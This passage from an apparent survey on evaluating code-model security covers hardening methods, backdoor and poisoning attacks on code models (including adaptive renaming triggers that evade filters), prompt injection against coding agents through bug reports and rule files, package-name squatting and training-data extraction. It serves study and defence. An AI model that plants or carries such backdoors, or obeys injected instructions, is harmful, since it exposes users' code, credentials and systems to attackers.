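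Sun and colleagues then developed SafeEdit, which takes a model edited by UltraEdit and trains it on general programming tasks, penalising changes to the edited weights. On the CodeGuard+ benchmark, SafeEdit raised secure-pass@1 for all eight models, from an average of 44.3 to 50.3 per cent. Some of this gain may be unrelated to security, since the original models didn't receive the extra programming training.

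### Time and tokens

Some methods take a lot of resources to prepare, and others slow down every task. The times for CoSec and model editing come from tests on a single graphics processor.

| Method | Cost of preparation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Security instruction | None | One sentence of input |
| Retrieved CWE entries | Building a searchable catalogue | One search and five entries of input |
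| SecGent | Building a searchable catalogue | Up to nine model calls for one program, instead of one |
| PRECEPT | 35,600 to 46,400 agent runs | 0.25 to 0.30 million input tokens, instead of 0.11 to 0.16 million |
| CoSec | 10 to 101 minutes | 1.4 to 3.2 times the normal generation time |
| DeepGuard | Fine-tuning | One extra pass over the prompt |
| UltraEdit | 57 to 103 seconds | Little or none |
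| SafeEdit | About 7 hours for LLaMA3.1-8B | Little or none |
| Reinforcement learning | Generating and testing many programs | None from the method itself |

SecGent makes at most nine calls, but Al Mamun and Uddin don't report how many tokens or how much time it used. PRECEPT's training runs each used 310,000 to 390,000 input tokens, which comes to somewhere between 11 and 18 billion in total for each agent. Other agents can reuse the library, however.

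A method that takes longer to prepare a model can take less total time if the model is heavily used. SafeEdit took about 5.5 hours longer than CoSec to prepare LLaMA3.1-8B, but generated each answer 1.2 seconds faster, so it would recover the extra preparation time after about 16,000 answers.

### The harmonic-mean score

Sun and colleagues rank hardening methods by the harmonic mean of the security rate S and the pass rate P:

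$$T = \frac{2SP}{S + P}$$

The score drops if either rate is low, so it reflects the damage from DINM, which lowered LLaMA3.1-8B's score from 49.0 to 37.1. But it doesn't measure how many programs are both secure and working.

Suppose 80 of 100 programs are secure and 50 of the same 100 work. The score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or 61.5 per cent. Only 50 programs work, so no more than 50 per cent can be both. If all 20 insecure programs are among the working ones, just 30 per cent are both. For any S and P above zero,

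$$\max(0,\ S + P - 1) \;\le\; \text{share that is both} \;\le\; \min(S, P) \;\le\; T$$

The score is therefore never below the highest share possible, and it is above it whenever the two rates differ.

The score can also rank methods in the wrong order. If 70 per cent of a method's programs are secure and 70 per cent work, the method scores 70, but as few as 40 per cent of its programs may be both secure and working. The method in the first example scores lower, but if all its working programs are secure, it produces more usable code.

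Taking the harmonic mean of separate pass and security rates can also hide large differences between methods. On DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, secure-pass@1 was 76.47 per cent for constrained decoding and 68.82 per cent for DeepGuard, a gap of almost 8 points. The harmonic means of the rates Huang and colleagues report for that model are 85.2 and 84.3.

In the model-editing study, the security rate comes from 24 prompts in Python, C and C++, while the pass rate comes from HumanEval's Python problems. Because the two rates cover different programs, the limits above don't apply, and the pass rate doesn't measure whether the code written for the security prompts worked. CodeGuard+ avoids this problem by testing each program for both security and function. An evaluator can report secure-pass@1 alongside the two separate rates, which show whether a method fails on function or security.

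### Whether the loss of function is inherent

These results may be evidence that making a model's code more secure can make it less likely to work, because the weights that affect security also affect general programming. DINM did more damage to working code as the number of edits grew. On LLaMA3.2-3B, Pass@1 fell from 26.7 per cent before editing to 23.1 per cent after 50 edits and 12.8 per cent after 710, while the security rate rose from 61.3 to 63.1 and then 70.6 per cent. More careful methods also made some of the stronger models produce less working code. DeepGuard reduced Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's rate of working code by 4 points, and SafeEdit lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's Pass@1 on HumanEval from 82.7 to 74.1 per cent.

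The other possible explanation for the loss of function is that the methods are imprecise. With the same 710 examples, applying UltraEdit to a different matrix in the layer reduced LLaMA3.1-8B's Pass@1 from 38.9 to 20.5 per cent, so much of the damage depends on which matrix is edited. SecGent improved both function and security for all five models. Every task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark has an official fix that passes both the functional and security tests, so at least for these tasks, a program can be secure without losing function.

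Over-strict code explains some of the losses. In Al Mamun and Uddin's directory-listing task, an automatically optimised prompt led GPT-OSS-20B to write code that rejected valid directories. All five programs passed the security tests, but only one passed the functional tests. All five SecGent programs passed both. Guidance can also break code without making it stricter. One principle in Codex's PRECEPT library recommended a Python formatting function that misreads the double braces in some web templates. On the ten command-injection tasks, the share of code that worked fell from 69 per cent without the library to 46 per cent with it. All of the working code was secure in both cases.

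Sometimes the requirements conflict. A limit on stored data protects a server's memory but blocks customers who need to store more, and a better model can't remove that conflict. Somebody has to decide which requests are legitimate, and the benchmark's tests reflect one decision. If the tests used a different limit, the same program might count as over-strict.

Most of the clearest losses in these studies come from blunt methods and over-strict code. Changing a model's weights may still cause a small, unavoidable loss, which SafeEdit's extra programming training could have hidden. A fair test would train two copies of one model for the same length of time, one with security examples and one with only general code, and compare their pass rates and secure-pass@1 on the same tasks.

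## Testing resistance to poisoned data and hostile instructions

The security benchmarks in the previous two sections don't test for backdoors or hostile instructions, so measuring a model's resistance to these attacks requires separate tests. The attacks differ in what the attacker controls, what they plant and when the effect appears.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker plants | When the effect appears |
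|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning without a trigger | Some training examples | A preference for insecure code | On ordinary prompts for the relevant task |
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger | Some training examples | A link between a pattern and an output | When the input contains that pattern |
| Backdoor with an adaptive trigger | Some training examples | A link between a way of altering programs and an output | When someone has altered the input in that way |
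| Instruction backdoor | The standing instructions of a customised model | A hidden rule | When the input meets the rule's condition |
| Prompt injection | A file, web page or bug report | Nothing in the model itself | When an agent reads the text |
| Registering an invented package | An entry in a public package registry | Malicious software under a name that models make up | When a user or agent installs it |

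In an example from *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a programmer needs a function that fills in a web page template. A clean model writes code that calls the web framework's own function, which makes hostile text harmless, while the poisoned model's code bypasses that protection by calling a template library directly. Both programs produce the page and look normal, but the poisoned model's lets an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers.

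A trigger only works if it reaches the model. If the model screens or summarises code, the attacker can put the trigger in the code they submit, but if it writes code for somebody else, the trigger has to be something the victim is likely to type. For example, *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) tests an instruction backdoor that responds to any program importing Flask, a popular web framework.

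### Scoring attacks and detectors

The basic measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

Clean performance is the model's score, such as pass@1, on inputs without the trigger. A competent attacker keeps it close to the original model's score so that ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* also counts how often the planted output appears without the trigger, since users may notice a backdoor that activates at random.

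An evaluator should run the same tests on an unpoisoned copy of the model, because it may also produce some of the output the attacker wants. *Poison with Style* (2026) tests an attack triggered by style rather than a fixed phrase. The poisoned model wrote code with faulty input checks (CWE-20) for 90.9 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 5.8 per cent of those without it. The original model's rate was 3.4 per cent, so the attack accounts for almost all of the faulty code written for prompts with the trigger. On one test of database injection (CWE-89), poisoning raised the rate of vulnerable code by about 57 points, from 10.4 to 67.2 per cent.

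Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. The F1 score is their harmonic mean. A detector can reduce attack success without finding every poisoned example, so it is also worth retraining the model on the filtered data and measuring the attack success rate again.

### From fixed triggers to adversarial renaming

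Early backdoors in code models used dead code as the trigger. A fixed trigger inserts the same block into every poisoned example, while a grammar trigger generates a slightly different block each time. With either trigger, a reviewer who notices one block can search for others like it.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, used renamed variables instead of dead code as the trigger. Their method, AFRAIDOOR, takes its trigger from the adversarial examples used in robustness tests. The researchers trained a small model on clean code and used its gradients to find variable names that pushed its output towards a chosen answer. They renamed the variables in 5 per cent of the training examples and replaced the correct answers in those examples with the chosen one. A model trained on this data learned to connect such renamings with that answer. The names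 differ from program to program, so the poisoned examples share no common block of code to search for.

The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will train. The small model had an older, simpler design than the three victim models, CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, yet the triggers worked on all of them. The table gives the average attack success rate, as a percentage, for two tasks, describing a function and naming it, before and after a filter removed suspicious examples. The last column gives the percentage of poisoned examples that three programmers found.

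| Trigger | Describing, no filter | Describing, filtered | Naming, no filter | Naming, filtered | Found by programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 8.23 | 100 | 12.71 | 100 |
| Grammar | 100 | 9.70 | 100 | 14.41 | 88.89 |
| Adaptive | 95.94 | 92.98 | 97.77 | 77.05 | 4.45 |

Adaptive triggers had a success rate a few points lower but were much harder to remove. They failed more often on short programs, which have fewer names to change. Across all three attacks, performance on clean inputs fell by an average of only 0.18 BLEU points. BLEU measures overlap with a reference text, and the original models scored between 17 and 46.

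This attack links robustness and security, because the same renaming that makes a clean model fail can serve as the trigger in a poisoned one. But a good robustness score is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, since a test with random names is unlikely to produce the renamings that the attacker taught the model to recognise. A defence against adversarial examples also doesn't necessarily stop backdoors, or vice versa. Yang and colleagues report that looking for out-of-place variable names, which had helped against adversarial examples, didn't find the adaptive triggers.

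AFRAIDOOR chooses each replacement name separately, and *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) argues that this often misses better combinations. The paper proposes triggers that depend less on the attacker having data similar to the victim's.

### Why filters and reviewers miss poisoned examples

The filter in the table is the spectral signature, a method that researchers first developed for other kinds of model. It represents each training example by the numbers $h_i$ that a trained model computes from it, and finds the direction $v$ in which these representations vary most. Each example then gets a score:

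$$s_i = \left((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average representation. Examples that share a trigger should lie far from the average in the same direction, so the defender removes those with the highest scores.

In an early test on CodeBERT, which Yang and colleagues cite, the method had a recall of 6.10 per cent and a precision of 8.63 per cent. At those rates, it would catch 61 of 1,000 poisoned examples and also remove about 650 clean ones. In another study that Yang and colleagues cite, developers trying to tell poisoned code from clean code reached an F1 of 0.43. The method's F1 would be about 0.07, although the two studies used different attacks and data.

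These results reflect particular past tests and aren't fixed properties of the methods. The early test used code search, where a model finds programs that match a description. When Yang, Xu and colleagues applied the spectral signature to function descriptions, it found about 95 per cent of the examples with fixed triggers. A single direction worked almost as well here as several, so the difference can't be due to some researchers having improved the method by using several.

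The filter found most of the grammar triggers on both tasks when 5 per cent of the data was poisoned, but none when 0.5 per cent was. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) retested fixed, grammar and adaptive triggers on CodeBERT, and all of them succeeded every time with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned. An evaluator who tests a detector only at 5 per cent will therefore overestimate it. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) reduce the amount of poisoned data further by choosing which examples to poison. They compare a model's output on each example with and without the trigger, and select the examples in which the trigger itself has the most influence.

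Poisoning attacks that use no trigger lack the clue these detectors depend on. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested three detection methods against such an attack (spectral signatures, clustering of the model's internal activity, and static analysis) and found significant limitations in all of them.

Human review is slow as well as unreliable. The three programmers took an average of 126 minutes to check 375 examples for adaptive triggers. At that rate, one person would need about 1,680 hours to check the full training set of 300,000 examples. The study is too small to support strong conclusions about reviewers in general, and its statistics are doubtful. It reports a p-value below 0.01 for the difference in review times, but a rank-sum test with three review times in each group can't give a value that low, even if the groups don't overlap.

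### Poisoning and scanning larger models

Earlier research assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Under that assumption, a larger training set makes a model harder to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish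 after the trigger.

At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

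This is strong evidence against relying on clean data to dilute poisoned documents, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents could make a commercial model write vulnerable code. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtle flaw that appears only in suitable programs might take more examples to teach. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

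People who download a model can test it for poisoning even though they can't inspect its training data. CodeScan, a tool by Yan and colleagues, requires only black-box access and works without prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to complete the planted code when given an ordinary prompt and the code's first token. The defender names a type of flaw and supplies 20 ordinary prompts where it could occur. CodeScan adds one candidate token at a time to the prompts, looks for program structures that recur across the completions, and uses GPT-5-mini to check whether a recurring structure contains the flaw. It compares structures because the planted code may use different variable names each time.

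The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models, most of them with 7 billion weights and the largest with 34 billion. It reached a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of about 0.98 on the poisoned 7-billion-weight models, and wrongly flagged 7.41 per cent of the clean ones. An older scanner that compares exact tokens flagged 70.37 per cent of the clean models. Much of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from GPT-5-mini, because asking that model to examine every set of completions also gave a recall of 1.00, with a false-alarm rate of 11.11 per cent. The search for recurring structures mainly saved time, cutting the average scan from about three hours to one.

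The false alarm rate of 7.41 per cent represents two of only 27 clean models, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 24 per cent. Even the reported rate would be a problem in routine screening. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, a scanner with perfect recall would also raise about 74 false alarms, for a precision of 1.3 per cent. The scan also checks only for flaws that the defender thinks to name, and the experiment used three.

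### Hostile text in files and bug reports

An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the training data. It works because a coding agent's model receives trusted and untrusted text in the same prompt. Since the agent can run commands, the attacker may be able to steal a file or change a program.

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested the code editor Cursor with 314 hostile instructions in five development scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 66.9 to 84.1 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports success rates of 41 to 84 per cent for the same attacks across Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Changing the underlying model, for example between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't prevent the attacks.

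Newer agents did better on another test. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) placed hostile instructions in emails, files and web pages, and succeeded in seven of 30 cases against Codex (23.3 per cent) and five of 30 against Claude Code (16.7 per cent). These results may reflect better protection, but the two tests used different attacks, so they don't show a trend. A difference of two cases is also far too small to rank the agents, and Claude Code's lower rate came with a substantial drop in completed tasks.

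Results also depend on what the injected instructions are. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), an agent running GPT-5.2 obeyed 98.9 per cent of injections in bug reports, but the instructions were only to create an unrelated file. An agent that follows a harmless instruction might still refuse to send somebody's password to a stranger. The rate shows that the agent didn't separate the bug report's content from its user's instructions, and measuring the possible damage would take a test with harmful instructions.

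### What protection costs in completed tasks

Adding a reminder that outside text is untrusted takes almost no effort, and a second model can also check the text for suspicious instructions. *Twin Agent* (2026) tested both defences on a subset of SWE-bench. Each improved security, and combining the two gave the best balance between security and completed tasks. But a detector that stops known attacks may miss one written to avoid it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and concluded that attacks adapted to leading defences succeed against them more than 85 per cent of the time. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of protection.

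Privilege separation limits what hostile text can reach. In the bug-fixing system that *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* describes, one agent reads the bug report but can't make the final changes. It can pass on only a bug category from a fixed list and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner uses these to write three possible repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks one, but can return only the plan's number. Another agent then edits a clean copy of the project without seeing any sentence from the report.

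This reduced attack success from 98.9 per cent to zero, and the design would give the same result for other instructions in the bug report. It also reduced the share of tasks solved from 68.3 to 45.0 per cent, probably because bug reports contain explanations that don't fit into categories and line numbers. The protected agent completed 42 fewer repairs across the 180 tasks, a drop of about a third. The same approach caused no measurable loss in performance in online shopping and calendar scheduling, where a rating or a time slot gives the agent most of what it needs.

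Whether the cost is worthwhile depends on how often hostile reports arrive and how much harm they do. Let q be the share of reports that contain an attack, V the value of a solved task and C the cost of a successful attack. The protection pays for itself if

$$0.989\,q\,C > 0.233\,V$$

where 0.233 is the drop in the share of tasks solved. If one successful attack does as much harm as 1,000 repairs do good, the protection is worthwhile once about one report in 4,200 is hostile. A team that accepts reports only from its own staff might reasonably choose the unprotected agent.

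Even with this design, a false bug report can direct the agent to the wrong lines, and the guarantee holds only if the project's own files are safe to read. *Takedown* (2025) raises a related problem with training models to distinguish data from instructions. Coding agents are supposed to obey rule files and tool descriptions, so an attacker who can edit one of these can put instructions in a trusted place. Tests of coding agents should therefore include hostile text in AGENTS.md and similar files as well as in web pages.

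### Invented package names

Most programs depend on software packages that programmers download from public registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. As *PackMonitor* (2026) explains, an attacker can collect the names that popular models invent most often and register malicious software under them. The attacker doesn't need to change the model or its input.

The best-known measurement of package hallucination, by Spracklen and colleagues, covered 16 models and, according to *PackMonitor*, more than a million package recommendations from about 40,000 programming questions. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight more models and found that 24.7 per cent of their Python package recommendations were invented. This average pools all the recommendations, so models that name many packages count for more.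 A Qwen model with only 1.5 billion weights produced 100,896 recommendations across the languages tested, and nearly half were invented. The average is a poor estimate for a frontier agent, which can also look up a package before installing it.

Retrieving relevant package information reduced the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent. Always choosing the most probable token reduced it to 19.3 per cent, but DoLa, a decoding method that compares the model's layers to make its output more factual, raised it to 32.3 per cent. Measurement errors can change the rate just as much. Counting Python's built-in modules as invented because they aren't in the public registry would also have raised the rate without defences to 32.3 per cent.

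Checking that a package exists won't catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore also counts a package as invented if somebody first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff. The same rule would be useful before installation, although it would also flag legitimate new packages. The paper also separates names that a model invents unprompted from those that appear because the user asked for a nonexistent package. An evaluator should report these separately and record how often each name recurs, since a name that appears once in a million answers is of little use to an attacker.

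### Which attacks researchers study

Researchers who study attacks against code models focus mainly on backdoors with triggers, and put much of their effort into making them harder to detect. Yang and colleagues had already noticed this in studies up to early 2024. Lee and colleagues were still testing five families of triggers on pre-trained code models in October 2026, and *AKRASIA* (2026) extends this work to models that reason before they write code. Research on prompt injection has grown alongside coding agents, but it uses different models and measures, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of backdoors.

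This emphasis poorly matches the risks that most users of coding agents face. To use a backdoor, an attacker must get examples into a training set, the examples must survive filtering and later training, and the attacker must then get the trigger into a prompt. Prompt injection may require only a comment on a public bug report, and to exploit a package name that a model has invented, an attacker need only register it. The last two attacks therefore seem easier, but the experiments measure only the success rate of attempted attacks, so they can't show how often attackers try each one.

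Poisoning deserves more attention from teams that fine-tune models on public code or download weights from strangers. They can scan the model for the flaws that matter most to them. They should repeat the scan on the version they will use, since quantisation can activate some backdoors. Interpretability tools need checking too, because they can contain backdoors. A team that uses a hosted agent can't filter the training data, but it can restrict what the agent reads, which commands it may run and which packages it may install.

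## Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

Public repositories contain passwords, home addresses and code that its owners never agreed to share, and a model trained on them may memorise some of it. Researchers test for this in two ways. In extraction, they give the model the beginning of a training text and check whether it produces the rest. In membership inference, they take a complete text and use the model's behaviour to guess whether that text was in the training data.

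### Extraction

An extraction test splits each training snippet into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The tester prompts the model with the prefix, generates m continuations and compares them with the true suffix. Over N snippets, the extraction rate is

$$\text{extraction rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{j \le m}\, \text{sim}(s_i, \hat{s}_{ij}) \ge \tau\right]$$

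where $s_i$ is the true suffix, $\hat{s}_{ij}$ is the j-th continuation and sim is a similarity score from 0 to 1. A threshold τ of 1 counts only exact copies, and a lower one also counts near copies.

Suppose a company's training data includes this function, and the prefix ends after the second line:

```python
def shipping_fee(city, weight):
    if city == "Lagos":
        return 4.20 + 1.15 * weight
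```

If the model continues with `return 4.20 + 1.15 * weight`, the continuation is an exact copy. The line `return 1.15 * weight + 4.20` is a near copy that reveals the same prices, while `return 5 + weight` is a plausible guess that reveals neither price. A snippet counts as extracted if at least one of five continuations is exact. If 30 of 3,000 snippets are extracted, the extraction rate is 1 per cent.

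The extraction rate rises with the number of attempts. A suffix that the model produces 10 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of appearing at least once in five continuations.

A match may not mean that the model memorised the snippet, because any competent model can complete a common loop or a standard licence. A tester can control for this by giving the same prompts to a reference model that wasn't trained on the snippets, and counting only the matches unique to the tested model. Reproducing a string that appears in a single training file, as a password might, is more worrying than reproducing a licence that appears in thousands. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses the definition of *k*-eidetic memorisation, which requires that a string be extractable and appear in at most *k* training examples.

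### Membership inference and ROC-AUC

A model usually finds text from its training data easier to predict than new text. The simplest membership score is therefore the loss, the model's average error per token:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A low loss suggests that the text x was in the training data. But repetitive text has a low loss even if it is new, so two other scores adjust for how predictable the text is:

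$$\text{size-adjusted loss} = \frac{L(x)}{z(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{reference gap} = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L(x)$$

Here z(x) is the size of the text after ordinary file compression. It is small for repetitive text but grows with length, so this score only suits snippets of similar length. $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of a reference model. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains two models on different halves of one dataset and uses each as the other's reference. Patterns common to both halves then cancel out, and the remaining difference in loss shows what a model learned only from its own half.

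The invented example below has three training snippets and three unseen ones of equal length.

| Snippet | In training data | Loss | Compressed size (bytes) | Loss per 1,000 bytes | Reference model's loss | Reference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.4 | 200 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | Yes | 1.6 | 280 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| C | Yes | 1.0 | 220 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| D | No | 0.5 | 120 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
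| E | No | 1.3 | 210 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| F | No | 2.2 | 250 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

A tester sets a threshold on the score to decide whether a snippet was in the training data. A more lenient threshold correctly flags more training snippets (true positives) but also wrongly flags more unseen ones (false positives). The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under the curve. This area equals the chance that a random training snippet scores as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

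The example has nine pairs, each with one training snippet and one unseen snippet. Loss ranks six pairs correctly, for a ROC-AUC of 6/9, or 0.67. It fails on snippet B, which is hard to predict even though it was in the training data. Adjusting for compressed size raises the ROC-AUC to 7/9, or 0.78, and the reference gap raises it to 8/9, or 0.89.

ROC-AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones with too many false positives to be useful. An evaluator should also report the share of training snippets correctly identified at a low false-positive rate, such as 1 per cent. The test should be repeated after quantising the model, because quantisation can change the result.

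### Why extraction is stronger evidence of harm

A successful extraction puts the secret itself in the output, where anyone can use it. Membership inference requires the attacker to have the text already, so it can support a guess about a password, but the attacker still has to make the guess. It can cause harm when a text's presence in the training data is itself sensitive, for instance if that presence confirms that a company's product contains a particular vulnerable function.

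A failed extraction is much weaker evidence of safety than a successful one is of leakage. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) tests models with canaries, which are made-up secrets that researchers plant in training data, and warns that other prompts or decoding methods might recover a canary that its tests missed. Its canaries are also neatly structured codes, so the results may not hold for real private records.

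### Secrets, personal data and licensed code

In 2024, Yizhan Huang and colleagues reported the best-known early leak, the extraction of 2,702 hard-coded credentials from GitHub Copilot. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang's team removed credentials from files on GitHub, asked Copilot to fill the gaps and filtered the answers, but made only limited checks of whether the credentials worked. The figure is therefore better read as a count of plausible credentials than working ones. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) cites another attack on commercial coding assistants that obtained 54 real email addresses and 314 physical addresses.

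Newer models still leak training data. Zhao and colleagues obtained API keys, which give programs access to paid services, from Qwen3-27B, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every key they found also appeared in public code on GitHub. This is good evidence of memorisation, because a model is very unlikely to invent a matching long random string. The researchers didn't test the keys, for ethical reasons, so some may no longer work. They published a few examples but no leak rate.

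The evidence on personal data is broader but less certain. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average of 92.6 confirmed leaks of personal data or secrets across five commercial models. They counted a string as confirmed if it appeared between 1 and 100 times on GitHub and two reviewers judged it to be real private information. This rule misses data that has since disappeared from GitHub, and it can count coincidences, because a model can easily generate a name or date of birth that belongs to a real person.

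Copied code is harder to recognise than a copied key because a model can change every line but keep the logic. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of copying in four open models. They selected up to 5,000 functions per dataset that contained logic an owner might want to protect. They gave the beginning of each function to each model and to an earlier version of it that hadn't had the final training on that data. A coding agent ran the original and generated functions on about ten inputs, and a function counted as copied if at least 80 per cent of the results matched.

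For 0.3 to 1.0 per cent of functions, only the later version produced a near-verbatim copy. For a further 0.3 to 3.4 per cent, only the later version reproduced the function's behaviour in code that looked different. In one case, it reproduced a function's fixed values for particular cities in a completely restructured program. For the largest model, a text comparison missed 92.2 per cent of the functions that the execution test flagged.

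A code owner who searches a model's output for copied lines could miss most of the copied logic. Some of the apparent copying may reflect improved programming ability, because the later versions had more training overall. The study also doesn't establish how many of the functions had licences restricting reuse, so its rates don't measure licence violations.

Running the functions took two to five minutes each, so Meeus and colleagues also tried using a language model as a judge. The best judge identified 68 per cent of the functional matches in one Python dataset and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other functions. Only about 2 per cent of the functions were true matches, so roughly four in ten of the functions it flagged would be false positives. A judge could select candidates for an execution test but shouldn't replace the test.

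### What agents expose from a user's own project

An agent can leak a password that was never in its training data, because it reads the user's files as it works. Extraction and membership tests don't detect this risk, and changing how the model was trained does little to reduce it.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. If a skill's script prints a password, the password enters the model's prompt, and the agent might then copy it into a log, a bug report or a request to another service. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that repository scanners miss leaks in output that nobody saves, and that benchmarks for such leaks under realistic conditions are lacking. An evaluator can run a simple test for these leaks by placing fake credentials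 in a project, giving the agent ordinary tasks and searching its prompts, logs, commits and network requests for the credentials.

Some leaks end up in public code. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and 2,117 of those (9 per cent) were valid. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns about a similar count for 2024 that such totals depend on what a scanner recognises and how it treats duplicates. These totals also don't show how many of the leaks agents caused.

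Secrets leaked from projects can also become training data. Developers train models on public repositories and, as Meeus and colleagues note, increasingly on users' coding sessions. A password that an agent exposes could therefore turn up in an extraction test of a later model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the resulting model. A training procedure M provides it at level (ε, δ) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

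$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. If we ignore the small allowance δ, one example can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1 and about 22,000 times at ε = 10.

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. Private training makes two changes. It first clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a length C, so that an unusual example can't have an unusually large effect. It then adds random noise, which hides most of the remaining effect of each example. For a batch of B examples with gradients $g_i$, the update uses

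$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right]$$

where σ sets the amount of noise. A pattern common to many examples pushes the weights repeatedly in the same direction, so the model can still learn it despite the noise. A password in one file usually can't have that effect.

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, tested this method on six models: CodeLlama-Python with 7 and 13 billion weights, CodeGen-Mono with 2 and 6 billion, and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion. They fine-tuned each model once without differential privacy and three times with it, at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1. The fine-tuning data came from 25 popular Python repositories that were newer than the models, so it couldn't have been in their pre-training data.

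The researchers ran an extraction test on 3,000 snippets from the training data. Each snippet had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and the models generated five continuations of each prefix. The researchers counted exact copies, and near copies with a CodeBLEU score above 0.85, but left out snippets that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models were most likely to memorise simple snippets and ones that occurred often.

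Differential privacy greatly reduced memorisation, and an analysis across all four settings found this effect highly significant (p < 0.001). Most of the reduction came at ε = 10, and the differences between the three privacy levels weren't significant. The drop varied by snippet type:

| Snippet type | Approximate number in the test | Drop in memorisation at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Import statements | 307 | About 100 per cent |
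| Licences | 21 | About 70 per cent |
| Control flow, such as conditions and loops | 432 | About 20 per cent |

Catal and colleagues write that effectiveness doesn't vary significantly between types, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Licences were the most memorised type, but their rate is based on only about 21 snippets. The small drop for control flow is more worrying because conditions and loops often contain a company's business rules, while import statements rarely contain anything private.

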